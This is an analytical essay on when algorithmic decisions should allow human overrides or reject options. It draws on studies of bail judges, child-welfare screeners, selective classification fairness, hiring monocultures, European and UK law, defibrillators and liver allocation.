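Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 of these judges in a large American city. A scoring system estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges departed from 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

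The law in that city gives bail judges a single aim: to release most defendants while keeping this kind of misconduct low. That makes judges easier to assess than managers or doctors, who may have several aims. Judges can still differ in how strict they are, so the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would then have the same misconduct rate, however strict the judge was, so any difference must come from which defendants the judge chose to release.

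### The outcomes nobody sees

A detained defendant can't miss a court date or commit a crime in the city, so nobody sees what he would have done if released. This missing-outcome problem affects any estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate, because the algorithm would have released some of the people whom a judge detained.

Judging an algorithm only by the released defendants can give the wrong answer. In an invented example, 1,000 defendants have low scores, and judges release 880 of them, of whom 114 (13%) commit misconduct. If the 120 detained defendants were like the rest, releasing everyone would also have led to a rate of 13%. But if the judges were good at spotting danger, and 60 of the 120 would have committed misconduct, the rate would have been 17.4%. An algorithm that released all 1,000 would then look much better than it was.

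Considering the best and worst cases is also not enough. If the researchers assumed that all detained defendants would have behaved well, or that all would have behaved badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

The researchers solved this problem by using the court's timetable. Judges worked in shifts, so defendants arrested at about the same time and place came before different judges more or less by chance. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released from that group was close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against his or her release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For all defendants together, the line reached a misconduct rate of 14.7%. They then repeated this with progressively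 lower score cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had used.

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. That share was still at least 87% when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that point.

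They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a 95% interval from roughly 41% to 97%. It rests on the finding that released defendants had a higher misconduct rate (15.9%) than the rate estimated for all defendants (14.7%). That gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate.

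### The judges who did better

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. These judges overrode it as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Both groups also gave extra weight to facts already included in the score. Among defendants with the same score, for instance, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole.

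The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information that the score left out. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts the score used. The model reproduces a judge's usual policy but leaves out day-to-day inconsistency and any private information. The better judges outperformed the models of their own decisions, so what they added was useful. The other judges did worse than the models of theirs, so they would have made better decisions by following their usual policy consistently.

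In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges also became more likely to detain unrelated defendants with low scores, with no detectable change in misconduct.

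Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Skill does persist, since performance in the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half. But years of experience and a law degree didn't predict it. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but a court could hardly use that to pick its judges.

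Judges' personal risks also affect how often they override recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, with little change in defendant misconduct. A judge who overrides less often may therefore be more worried about blame without being any better informed about which defendants are dangerous.

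### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, report a more favourable result for human judgement. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child, calculated from public records. A software fault fed some wrong data into the calculation, often zeros in place of real entries, so some of the scores shown were wrong, though mostly not by much. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 referrals.

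The screeners used the scores. They sent 58% of the highest-risk cases for investigation before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. But they didn't rely on the scores alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families sent for investigation and opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others.

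The screeners were not as good at noticing scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners sent on 66% of all marked cases for investigation, and 57% of those marked by mistake. The lower rate for mistakes is in the right direction, but more than half of those families were still investigated.

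De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons for the good results. The screeners heard the call and could look up the original records, so they often had the correct information when the tool's data was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people trained with the tool would do as well. The study uses past decisions, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered.

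The measure of success is also weaker than in the bail study. A "correct" score is only the score the algorithm would have given with the right facts, and it may still be wrong about the child. Outcomes are missing here too, because no social worker visited the families whose cases the screeners dropped.

The two studies can be reconciled because people faced a different task in each. In Allegheny County, they had to notice when an algorithm's data were wrong. A record that shows three earlier investigations where the tool has counted none is close to a broken-leg case, because the fact is specific, easy to check and missing from the formula. In the bail study, the algorithm's data were usually right, and the judges were trying to predict behaviour better than it could. People may well be good at the first task and poor at the second, though confirming this would take a study of both tasks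 in one workplace.

### Doctors who depart from guidelines or AI

The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues review is mixed, and much of it concerns written guidelines. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied doctors who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that differences in how much patients would benefit did not justify most of the departures. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. They may do so because they know more, in which case some departures are sensible.

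Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not make their decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had information about the patient's context. This is consistent with the child-welfare result, where people had their own sources to compare with the score. The finding doesn't show how often doctors are right when they reject the AI's answer, which a hospital would need to know before allowing or forbidding overrides.

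One way to limit overrides is the MASAI trial's instruction to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This comes close to allowing overrides only in broken-leg cases, but the trial didn't test the instruction separately.

### Overrides and reject rules

A reject rule makes exceptions too, but it selects them by a fixed test. The same scan gets the same treatment whenever it arrives, and a clinic can try the rule on past cases before using it. The rule also sends the exceptions for a second answer instead of treating the program's answer as wrong and reversing it. If the program is wrong on 30% of a group of 200 scans, reversing all its answers adds 80 errors, while passing the scans to Dr Reyes, who gets 15% of such scans wrong, removes 30.

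Studies of overrides are therefore weak evidence about whether a reject rule picks the right cases. They are more relevant to how well a person would decide the cases it declines. A judge who receives a declined case is likely to be as inconsistent as one who overrides a score, and to count some facts twice. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm overall, so a court shouldn't assume they would do better on the defendants with the least certain predictions. Some might, as Dr Reyes does on the declined scans, but the court would have to measure how they do on those cases.

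Missing outcomes can again make that measurement difficult. If an algorithm declines a case and the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether the judge was right. The problem is usually smaller in medicine, because a disease that a doctor misses is often detected later, as interval cancers are.

A reject rule can't detect a broken leg, because it uses only the classifier's measurements, and the professor's are the same as they were last week. A novelty score doesn't help either, since none of those measurements is unusual. So even a clinic that puts every scan through one program needs a way for staff to report problems such as a scan labelled with the wrong patient's name.

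A clinic can let staff override its diagnostic program only because of facts that they can check and the program doesn't have, and ask them to write down the reason before they learn the diagnosis. Once 100 overridden cases have confirmed diagnoses, the clinic can count how often the staff were right. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the staff were right in only 30 cases, the overrides added 40 errors, and the clinic should narrow the list of permitted reasons. If the staff were right in 60, the overrides probably helped, but the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so 60 is barely enough to show it.

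## Is it fair to send some people to a different decision-maker?

Sending some people to a different decision-maker is fair if they get a decision at least as good as the program's and there is a good reason for any extra delay or scrutiny they face. A reject option can fail this test for one group of people while doing well on average. Putting everyone through one program can also be unfair, because the program may be much less accurate for some people than for others.

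### How a reject option can widen the gap

Suppose a program reads scans from two groups of 1,000 patients each and gets 50 wrong in group 1 and 200 wrong in group 2. With a reject option, it withholds 100 scans from each group, and in both groups 35 of those were scans it had gotten wrong.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reject option | 50 in 1,000 (5.0%) | 200 in 1,000 (20.0%) | 15.0 points |
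| With a reject option | 15 in 900 (1.7%) | 165 in 900 (18.3%) | 16.7 points |

Both groups have a lower error rate than before, but the program withheld 70% of its errors in group 1 and only 17.5% in group 2. Withholding scans at random would have left the gap between the groups' error rates at 15 points. To narrow the gap, the program would have to withhold at least 16 more errors in group 2 than in group 1.

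These are selective errors, so they leave out the withheld scans. If a radiologist makes 10 errors on the withheld scans from each group, whole-system error is 2.5% in group 1 and 17.5% in group 2, and the gap is back to 15 points. If she makes 5 errors in group 1 and 20 in group 2, the gap is 16.5 points. A hospital should therefore compare groups on whole-system error as well, because that is what patients experience.

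*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports such widening gaps in five datasets on which earlier work had shown that classifiers relied on a misleading cue.

| Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy on the worst group as the program declined more cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | The person's gender | Fell |
| Water birds and land birds | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
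| Fluid around the lungs on X-rays | A chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| Toxic online comments | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Words such as "not" | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy improved in all five. The X-rays show why the average can mislead. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a program can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet. In the sentence task, the worst group benefited, but less than the next-worst group. When the program decided only half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst.

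The results show that a clinic can't detect the problem from the average. They don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked data with known misleading cues.

### Why low confidence misses the weaker group's errors

A confidence threshold can't remove confident errors, and the worst-performing groups in these data had far more than their share of such errors. Jones and colleagues analyse this by giving each answer a margin, which equals the program's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. A reject option removes only the answers with margins close to zero.

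Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The program is right in 93% of this group's cases, and declining every case with a confidence below 1 raises its accuracy on the rest to 99%. If a second group's curve has the same shape but a mean of −0.5, the program is right in only 31% of that group's cases. The same threshold then lowers its accuracy to 18%, because most of its confident answers for that group are wrong.

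The paper proves a general version of this for symmetrical curves that are "left-log-concave", which means the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. Bell curves have this property. With such a curve, a stricter threshold raises accuracy if the program starts out right at least half the time, and lowers it otherwise. The worst group in the hair-colour data started below 50%, and its accuracy fell.

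A group that starts above 50% accuracy usually gains, but it may gain less than its share. To measure this, the researchers compare the program with a hypothetical rule that withholds the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the two-group example, the program withheld 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones. The group-blind rule would leave error rates of about 3.9% and 16.3%, a gap of 12 points instead of the program's 16.7. Nobody could use this rule in practice, since it requires knowing which answers are wrong, but the real programs did substantially worse than it for the worst groups.

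The theory also explains why the yardstick is hard to match. A program first declines the cases it can barely decide. Group 2 has four times the error rate of group 1, so to match the yardstick for group 2, the program must find that the share of barely decidable cases is at least four times as large in group 2 as in group 1. In the researchers' simulations, groups rarely met this condition.

The remedy they tested changes how the program is trained, before anyone adds a reject option. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Programs trained with group DRO had similar accuracy across groups, and declining cases then helped the worst group about as much as the yardstick would, apart from small gaps in the bird and X-ray data. The method needs to know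 each training example's group, which many hospitals don't record. Still, the results support making a program about equally accurate for all groups before letting it decline cases.

### When a referral is a benefit

Jones and colleagues left open whether it is fair for a program to decline one group's cases more often than another's. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports these rates for programs that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. The programs declined about 20% of predictions overall. The rates were similar for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender (19% to 22%), but higher in school years 9 to 11 (22% to 29%) than in years 5 to 8 (15% to 18%). The paper doesn't treat this difference as unfair, because no group's rate was too high given the difficulty of its cases.

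That defence works only if the cases really are harder. A program's confidence can also be low because its estimates for a group are inaccurate. Suppose a lender's program decides only when its confidence is at least 80%. It estimates a 70% chance of repayment for each member of a group of recent immigrants, but 90% of them repay. They all wait for a manual review, though the lender could approve them immediately if it recalibrated the program for this group.

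Equal rejection rates are also a doubtful target, because they usually conflict with equal selective error. In the two-group example, the program declined a tenth of each group's scans and was still eleven times as likely to be wrong about group 2. To equalize the error rates, it would have to decline many more of group 2's scans. Whether that would help or harm group 2 depends on what happens to the declined scans.

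In breast screening, a second look is mostly a benefit. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied 109 American sites where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Under the new procedure, a program helped the radiologist, and a breast specialist reviewed any scan that the radiologist cleared but the program rated above a fixed limit. Specialists reviewed 8% of 208,891 scans. The sites found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 4.6 in an earlier period without the program, a rise of 21.6%. The rise was between 20.4% and 22.7% in every racial and breast-density group that the researchers had chosen in advance.

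Recalls were less evenly spread. For every 1,000 scans in each group, the new procedure led to about 10 more recalls and 0.7 more cancers found among Hispanic women, compared with about 5 more recalls and 1.2 more cancers found among white women. This difference may be due to chance, since the researchers found no significant difference in the procedure's effect between racial groups. But it illustrates why equal gains in detection aren't enough to show that a procedure is fair.

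The study is encouraging but not conclusive, because it compared two periods instead of randomly assigned groups, and most of its authors worked for the program's maker. It also can't separate the specialist's contribution from the help the program gave the first radiologist.

### When a referral is a burden

Loan applicants are less likely to welcome a second look. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a reject option creates a "two-track" process. People with long credit records get a quick decision, made with the program's help. People with thin or incomplete records, who are more often from historically marginalised groups, wait longer for a loan officer to decide without the program, and loan officers differ in how they decide. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay can face different procedures because the program had less data on people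 like one of them.

A referral can also put a person under suspicion. If a program that checks benefit claims for fraud passes uncertain cases to an investigator, an honest claimant may have to hand over bank statements and answer questions for weeks, and at best she receives the money she was already owed.

Sargeant and colleagues discuss an alternative called "selective friction", in which the human decision-maker sees every prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Everyone gets the same kind of process. They argue that this is legally safer than withholding the prediction, but acknowledge that it may not lead to better decisions. A lender might treat the flag as a reason to refuse a loan, even when the prediction favoured approval.

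There is little evidence on accuracy. The conservation experiment described earlier supports withholding the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues say that most lenders' overrides are no better than random, but they cite the study of bail judges, which is weak evidence about lenders. A lender choosing between the two designs may have to give up some accuracy for more equal treatment, and would need its own data to find out how much.

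### Changing the borderline answers

*Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification*, a 2012 paper by Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang, proposes a different use of low confidence. To reduce discrimination, their program changes its own borderline answers, giving the favourable answer to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to members of the favoured group. Kamiran and his colleagues call this "reject option based classification", although the program decides every case itself.

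Suppose a program approves loans for 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, and a decision counts as borderline if the program's confidence in it is below 60%. Among the borderline cases, the program approved 50 men and refused 50 women. Reversing those 100 decisions gives 450 approvals in each group.

Reversing these decisions loses little accuracy if the probabilities are right. Each decision had a 50% to 60% chance of being correct before it was reversed, and has a 40% to 50% chance afterwards. Reversing 100 of them adds at most 20 errors on average, and about 10 if the probabilities are evenly spread. Reversing 100 decisions about which the program was 95% sure would add about 90.

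The method is easiest to defend when the lender has reason to think the program scores women too low, perhaps because past loan officers refused many who would have repaid. The reversals may then correct errors. But if the scores are accurate for both sexes, the method refuses a man and approves a woman who have the same chance of repaying, which treats individuals unequally to make the groups' totals equal. In some countries the method is probably also unlawful, because the program uses a person's sex to decide the case.

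### Treating like cases alike

The oldest argument for uniform processing is the principle, usually traced to Aristotle, that one should treat like cases alike. The legal scholar Peter Westen objected in 1982 that the principle is empty until someone specifies which similarities matter. For example, two people may be equally likely to repay a loan even though the program has more information about one than the other.

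Suppose Ana and Ben each have an 85% chance of repaying a loan. A lender's program has ten years of Ana's payment records and gives her a score of 0.85. It has six months of Ben's and gives him 0.70. If the lender approves everyone who scores 0.75 or more, Ana is approved and Ben is refused. If the program instead refers everyone who scores between 0.60 and 0.80 to a loan officer, Ana still gets her loan at once, and the officer can ask Ben for his rent receipts.

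Uniform processing puts Ana and Ben through the same procedure but gives them different results. With the reject option, Ben's case goes to a loan officer, which makes the same result more likely if she can recognise a reliable borrower. If she can't, Ben has waited two weeks for a decision no better than the program's. The principle of treating like cases alike therefore supports either policy, depending on whether it applies to procedures or to results.

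A reject rule meets the principle for procedures, since it always sends identical files to the same place. But if the fallback is an individual, identical files can still get different answers. A uniform fallback, such as the same further test for every patient the classifier declines to classify, avoids this.

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, defended rules more boldly in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. He accepted that a rule treats some unlike cases alike, and argued that this is often right. One of his examples is a compulsory retirement age for airline pilots. Some pilots over the limit are fit to fly, but testing each pilot would bring its own errors. Schauer also argued that individual judgement relies on generalisations too. A loan officer who trusts Ben because he has kept the same job for three years relies on a belief about people who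 keep their jobs.

The studies of hiring managers and bail judges support Schauer's view. His argument is weaker when the individual assessment is more accurate than the rule. For example, a reliable medical test for pilots would remove most of the reason for a fixed retirement age. His argument is also a weak objection to a reject rule, which is itself a general rule.

### A right to be an exception

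Some people will always be exceptions to a rule, and the rule's average accuracy doesn't help them. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that before a decision-maker makes a decision that harms someone based on a program's answer, it must be sufficiently confident that the person isn't an exception, however accurate the program is on average. The greater the harm, the more confident the decision-maker must be.

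One proposal is that decision-makers should weigh the harm a decision could do, its individualisation (how much relevant information about the person the rule uses), and the uncertainty that remains. Individualisation alone isn't enough, and adding details can increase uncertainty. For example, a program that compares a patient with similar past patients will find fewer who resemble her if its makers add her height and weight at every age.

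To show that uncertainty matters separately, they imagine officials deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life because it might one day commit murder. Even a rule that used everything anyone could know about a newborn wouldn't justify confining the child, because too much of its life is still undetermined.

The proposal has a precedent in American criminal law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences. Judges and juries could still impose the death penalty, but only after considering the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

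A person can invoke the right without proving that the program made a mistake. A defendant jailed before trial can't show that he would have come back to court, but he can show that the judge relied on an unsuitable rule. A court that set bail by tossing a coin would wrong even the defendants for whom the result happened to be right. A decision-maker who has taken proper care may make a mistake without violating the right.

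A reject rule with unequal costs puts part of this into practice. Suppose that passing a case on costs 2 and wrongly refusing a loan costs 20. The program should refuse an applicant only if it estimates at least a 90% chance that she won't repay, since at 90% the expected cost of refusing her is 20 × 0.1 = 2, the same as passing her case on. If a wrong refusal costs 200, because she would lose her home, the threshold rises to 99%. The threshold increases with the harm, as Cen and Raghavan recommend, though they leave open how to measure harm.

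But a threshold protects only the exceptions on which the program has low confidence, and the rest are confidently misjudged. Cen and Raghavan point out that if decision-makers could identify a rule's exceptions in advance, they could correct the rule. They also want people to be able to contest a decision, in three steps modelled on American employment discrimination law. The person first shows that the decision-maker neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken excessive resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person can then win by proposing a better procedure without those drawbacks.

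Cen and Raghavan's proposal would shift much of the burden of proof to the state. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that a judge had consulted a secret risk-scoring method when sentencing him. He lost, partly because the court thought he could have checked the information about himself that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan reply that checking this information doesn't show whether the method suited his case. Under their proposal, the state would have to show that it did.

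The proposal is less helpful when every option harms someone. Cen and Raghavan advise choosing the less harmful option if uncertainty is too high, which makes sense in sentencing. That advice gives little guidance to a call screener deciding whether to investigate a family, because an unnecessary investigation harms the parents and a missed one may harm the child. A right to careful treatment also doesn't help much if the person providing it makes worse decisions than the program.

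The argument is strongest for people with facts the program lacks, such as the professor's broken leg. A right to present such facts and have someone check them would help real exceptions without reopening the decision for everyone who dislikes the result.

### The same rejection everywhere

One employer's mistake about an applicant does limited damage if other employers judge for themselves. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman worry that when many employers use the same algorithm, someone it misjudges may be shut out everywhere. Their concern is about a whole market using one procedure, and it applies even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

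*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. Pymetrics built a separate model for most positions, and on average these models recommended against 42% of applicants. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten. If the ten results had been independent, each with a 42% chance of being negative, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but the paper's own analysis also found more repeated rejections than chance would produce.

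Not all of this excess is unfair. Some people may be less suited to most of the jobs, and independent employers would also reject them repeatedly. The researchers point to an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large American firms, in which repeated rejections were about as common as chance predicted. But that study used made-up applicants, who probably differed from one another less than real people do.

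The researchers got better evidence from a simulation that ran every applicant through every model. They found no applicant whom every model would have rejected, but some people would have had to apply very widely. Applicants would need to make 25 applications each to bring the share rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the results were independent.

In these data, putting everyone through the same kind of program also didn't guarantee equal treatment of groups. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is within the American "four-fifths" guideline for hiring. But in about 11% of individual positions, the recommendation rate for Black applicants fell outside the guideline by a statistically significant margin, even though pymetrics tries to remove such bias from each model. The applications date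 from 2018 to 2022, so newer screening programs may behave differently.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, however many algorithms employers use. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. With a shared random ranking, the first firm takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up, so each candidate has a one in three chance of getting no job. If each firm has its own random ranking, a candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three. A candidate turned down by one firm may still be hired by the next, because the best candidates have already been hired.

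This is a good reply to the claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people unemployed, but it is less convincing about which people end up unemployed. If the two firms hire again every year and the shared ranking never changes, the same candidate could miss out ten years in a row. With new random rankings each year, the chance of that is about one in 59,000. Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms often adjust their algorithms, but an adjustment won't necessarily help the candidate ranked last.

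The reply also depends on there being a fixed number of places, so that when one person is turned down, someone else gets the place. Diagnoses aren't limited in this way. If every hospital uses the same program and it misses a patient's unusual tumour, a second opinion from another hospital will miss it too, and no other patient benefits.

Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to introduce some randomness, for example by choosing at random among several equally accurate programs for each applicant. This spreads the mistakes over more people with little loss of accuracy. But two identical applications can then get different answers, which treating like cases alike was supposed to prevent. A reject option could make results vary across firms in a more reasoned way, by sending applicants the program is unsure about to a person at each firm. Applicants whom the program confidently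 misjudges would still get the same result everywhere.

### What the law requires

The law gives people some protection from fully automated decisions, but it rarely links that protection to how sure the program was. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

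In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still covers a system that includes an employee who nearly always follows the score.

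A reject option doesn't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, because it sends the doubtful cases to a person while the confident ones are more likely to be fully automated. An applicant refused with 99% confidence has the same claim to human review as one whose case was doubtful. A lender that automates its confident refusals needs a way for those applicants to object too.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Sargeant and colleagues explain that new Articles 22A to 22D permit most solely automated decisions by default. The main remaining restriction is on decisions that use specially protected data, such as health or ethnicity data. For other significant decisions, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

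These safeguards apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can define what that means, and until they or the courts do, a firm may be tempted to add a reviewer mainly to avoid the safeguards. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recording how uncertain the program was, whether the reviewer agreed and why. These records would show whether reviewers ever disagree with the program.

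A reject rule may also break British discrimination law. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and the law allows almost no defence for it. Sargeant and colleagues think a single confidence threshold for everyone probably isn't direct discrimination, because a program can be uncertain for many reasons. A separate threshold for each race or sex is riskier, even if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group.

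Indirect discrimination is the more likely problem. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a slower and less consistent process is such a disadvantage. The lender would then have to show that passing uncertain cases on reduces errors, and that recalibrating the program or flagging its doubtful predictions wouldn't do as well. Their argument is plausible for loans, but it would be harder to make for the breast-screening patients who got a specialist's attention.

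Public bodies have a further duty to look for such problems. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. A public body that buys a program with a reject option should therefore check the program's errors and rejection rates by group before using it.

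Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" systems to design them for human oversight, so that people can understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to decide every case, and it covers the program's confident answers as well as its doubtful ones. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), these duties have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

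English law also has a rule about exceptions that long predates AI. When a statute gives a public body discretion, the body must not "fetter" it by applying a policy so rigidly that it ignores individual circumstances. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen objected, having spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. A ministry that handles many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

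The rule doesn't bind private lenders, and it doesn't apply where the statute leaves no discretion. It also doesn't require a public body to send doubtful cases to a person. A council with discretion over housing grants could put every application through one program, but an official must be free to depart from the result and must consider an applicant's argument that the program left out something important.

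## In which settings is one procedure for every case justified?

One procedure for every case is justified when nobody better can decide in time, when making an exception for one person takes a place from another, when results have to be comparable, or when people can get themselves treated as exceptions. It is also justified when the available experts do worse than the rule, as most of the bail judges did, or have no time for more cases. All of these conditions can change, and some stop holding as soon as a different person is involved.

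### No time to ask anyone

An automated external defibrillator (AED) lets an untrained person treat a cardiac arrest in a gym or a railway station. The rescuer sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device reads the heart's electrical signal and makes what the manufacturer Philips (2017) calls a "shock/no-shock decision". A shock can stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. It doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity (asystole), and it can harm one that is beating normally.

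A reject option would be useless in an automated external defibrillator (AED), because if the device abstained, the patient would get no shock, just as when it advises against one. Asking an expert would take too long. First-aid courses commonly teach that the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for each minute without a shock if no one gives CPR, and by 3% to 4% if someone does. After advising against a shock, an AED usually tells the rescuer to give CPR for two minutes and then reads the heart rhythm again, so a cardiologist who needed three minutes to answer a call would be slower than the second reading.

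Since an automated external defibrillator decides alone, it has to be accurate. The American Heart Association's standards, as *Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms* describes them, require a sensitivity above 90% for rhythms that need a shock. Specificity must be above 95% for other rhythms and above 99% for a normal heartbeat. The specificity standards are stricter because most of the rhythms a device analyses don't need a shock. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, analysed 1,600 recordings, only 85 of which showed a rhythm that needed a shock. The device in the study advised three needless shocks, while one that barely met the standards would have advised about 71.

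It also missed 9 of the 85. Seven of those misses were among 12 recordings of two difficult rhythms, a weak form of fibrillation and a very fast heartbeat. A reject option might have flagged these 12, but an untrained rescuer couldn't have acted on the warning.

The only help the device can get is a better recording. The association's standards apply to clean recordings, and chest compressions add a lot of noise. In *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, a commercial algorithm detected every case of ventricular fibrillation on clean recordings but only 72% on recordings with noise from compressions. Many AEDs that detect movement therefore tell the rescuer to stop touching the patient, then restart the analysis. This is like retaking a blurred photograph of the retina, except that every pause in compressions interrupts the patient's circulation. *Clinical performance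 of AED shock advisory system* tested a newer algorithm that reads the signal during compressions and needs only five seconds without them. In real cardiac arrests, its sensitivity was 94.9% and its specificity at least 99.3%, although during compressions it correctly advised against a shock in only 86.5% of asystole cases.

The argument for leaving every decision to the device no longer holds once an ambulance crew arrives, because a paramedic can read the signal on a screen about as fast as the algorithm can. Philips's description also covers professional monitors, on which the automatic mode is an optional extra. The same algorithm can therefore decide alone in a gym and alongside a paramedic in an ambulance. The argument doesn't apply to most medical scans, because a radiologist's answer an hour later is usually soon enough.

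### One person's exception is another person's loss

A donated liver can go to only one patient, whereas a radiologist can take a second look at one woman's mammogram without depriving another woman of screening. In the United States, a formula uses blood tests to give each patient waiting for a liver a MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). Patients with higher scores have a greater risk of dying without a transplant and get a higher place in the queue.

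The formula does not account for some dangers. A patient with liver cancer may have good blood tests and still die if the tumour spreads before a liver becomes available. Hospitals can therefore request exception points, which raise such a patient's score. This is a reasonable broken-leg exception, but everyone the patient overtakes waits longer.

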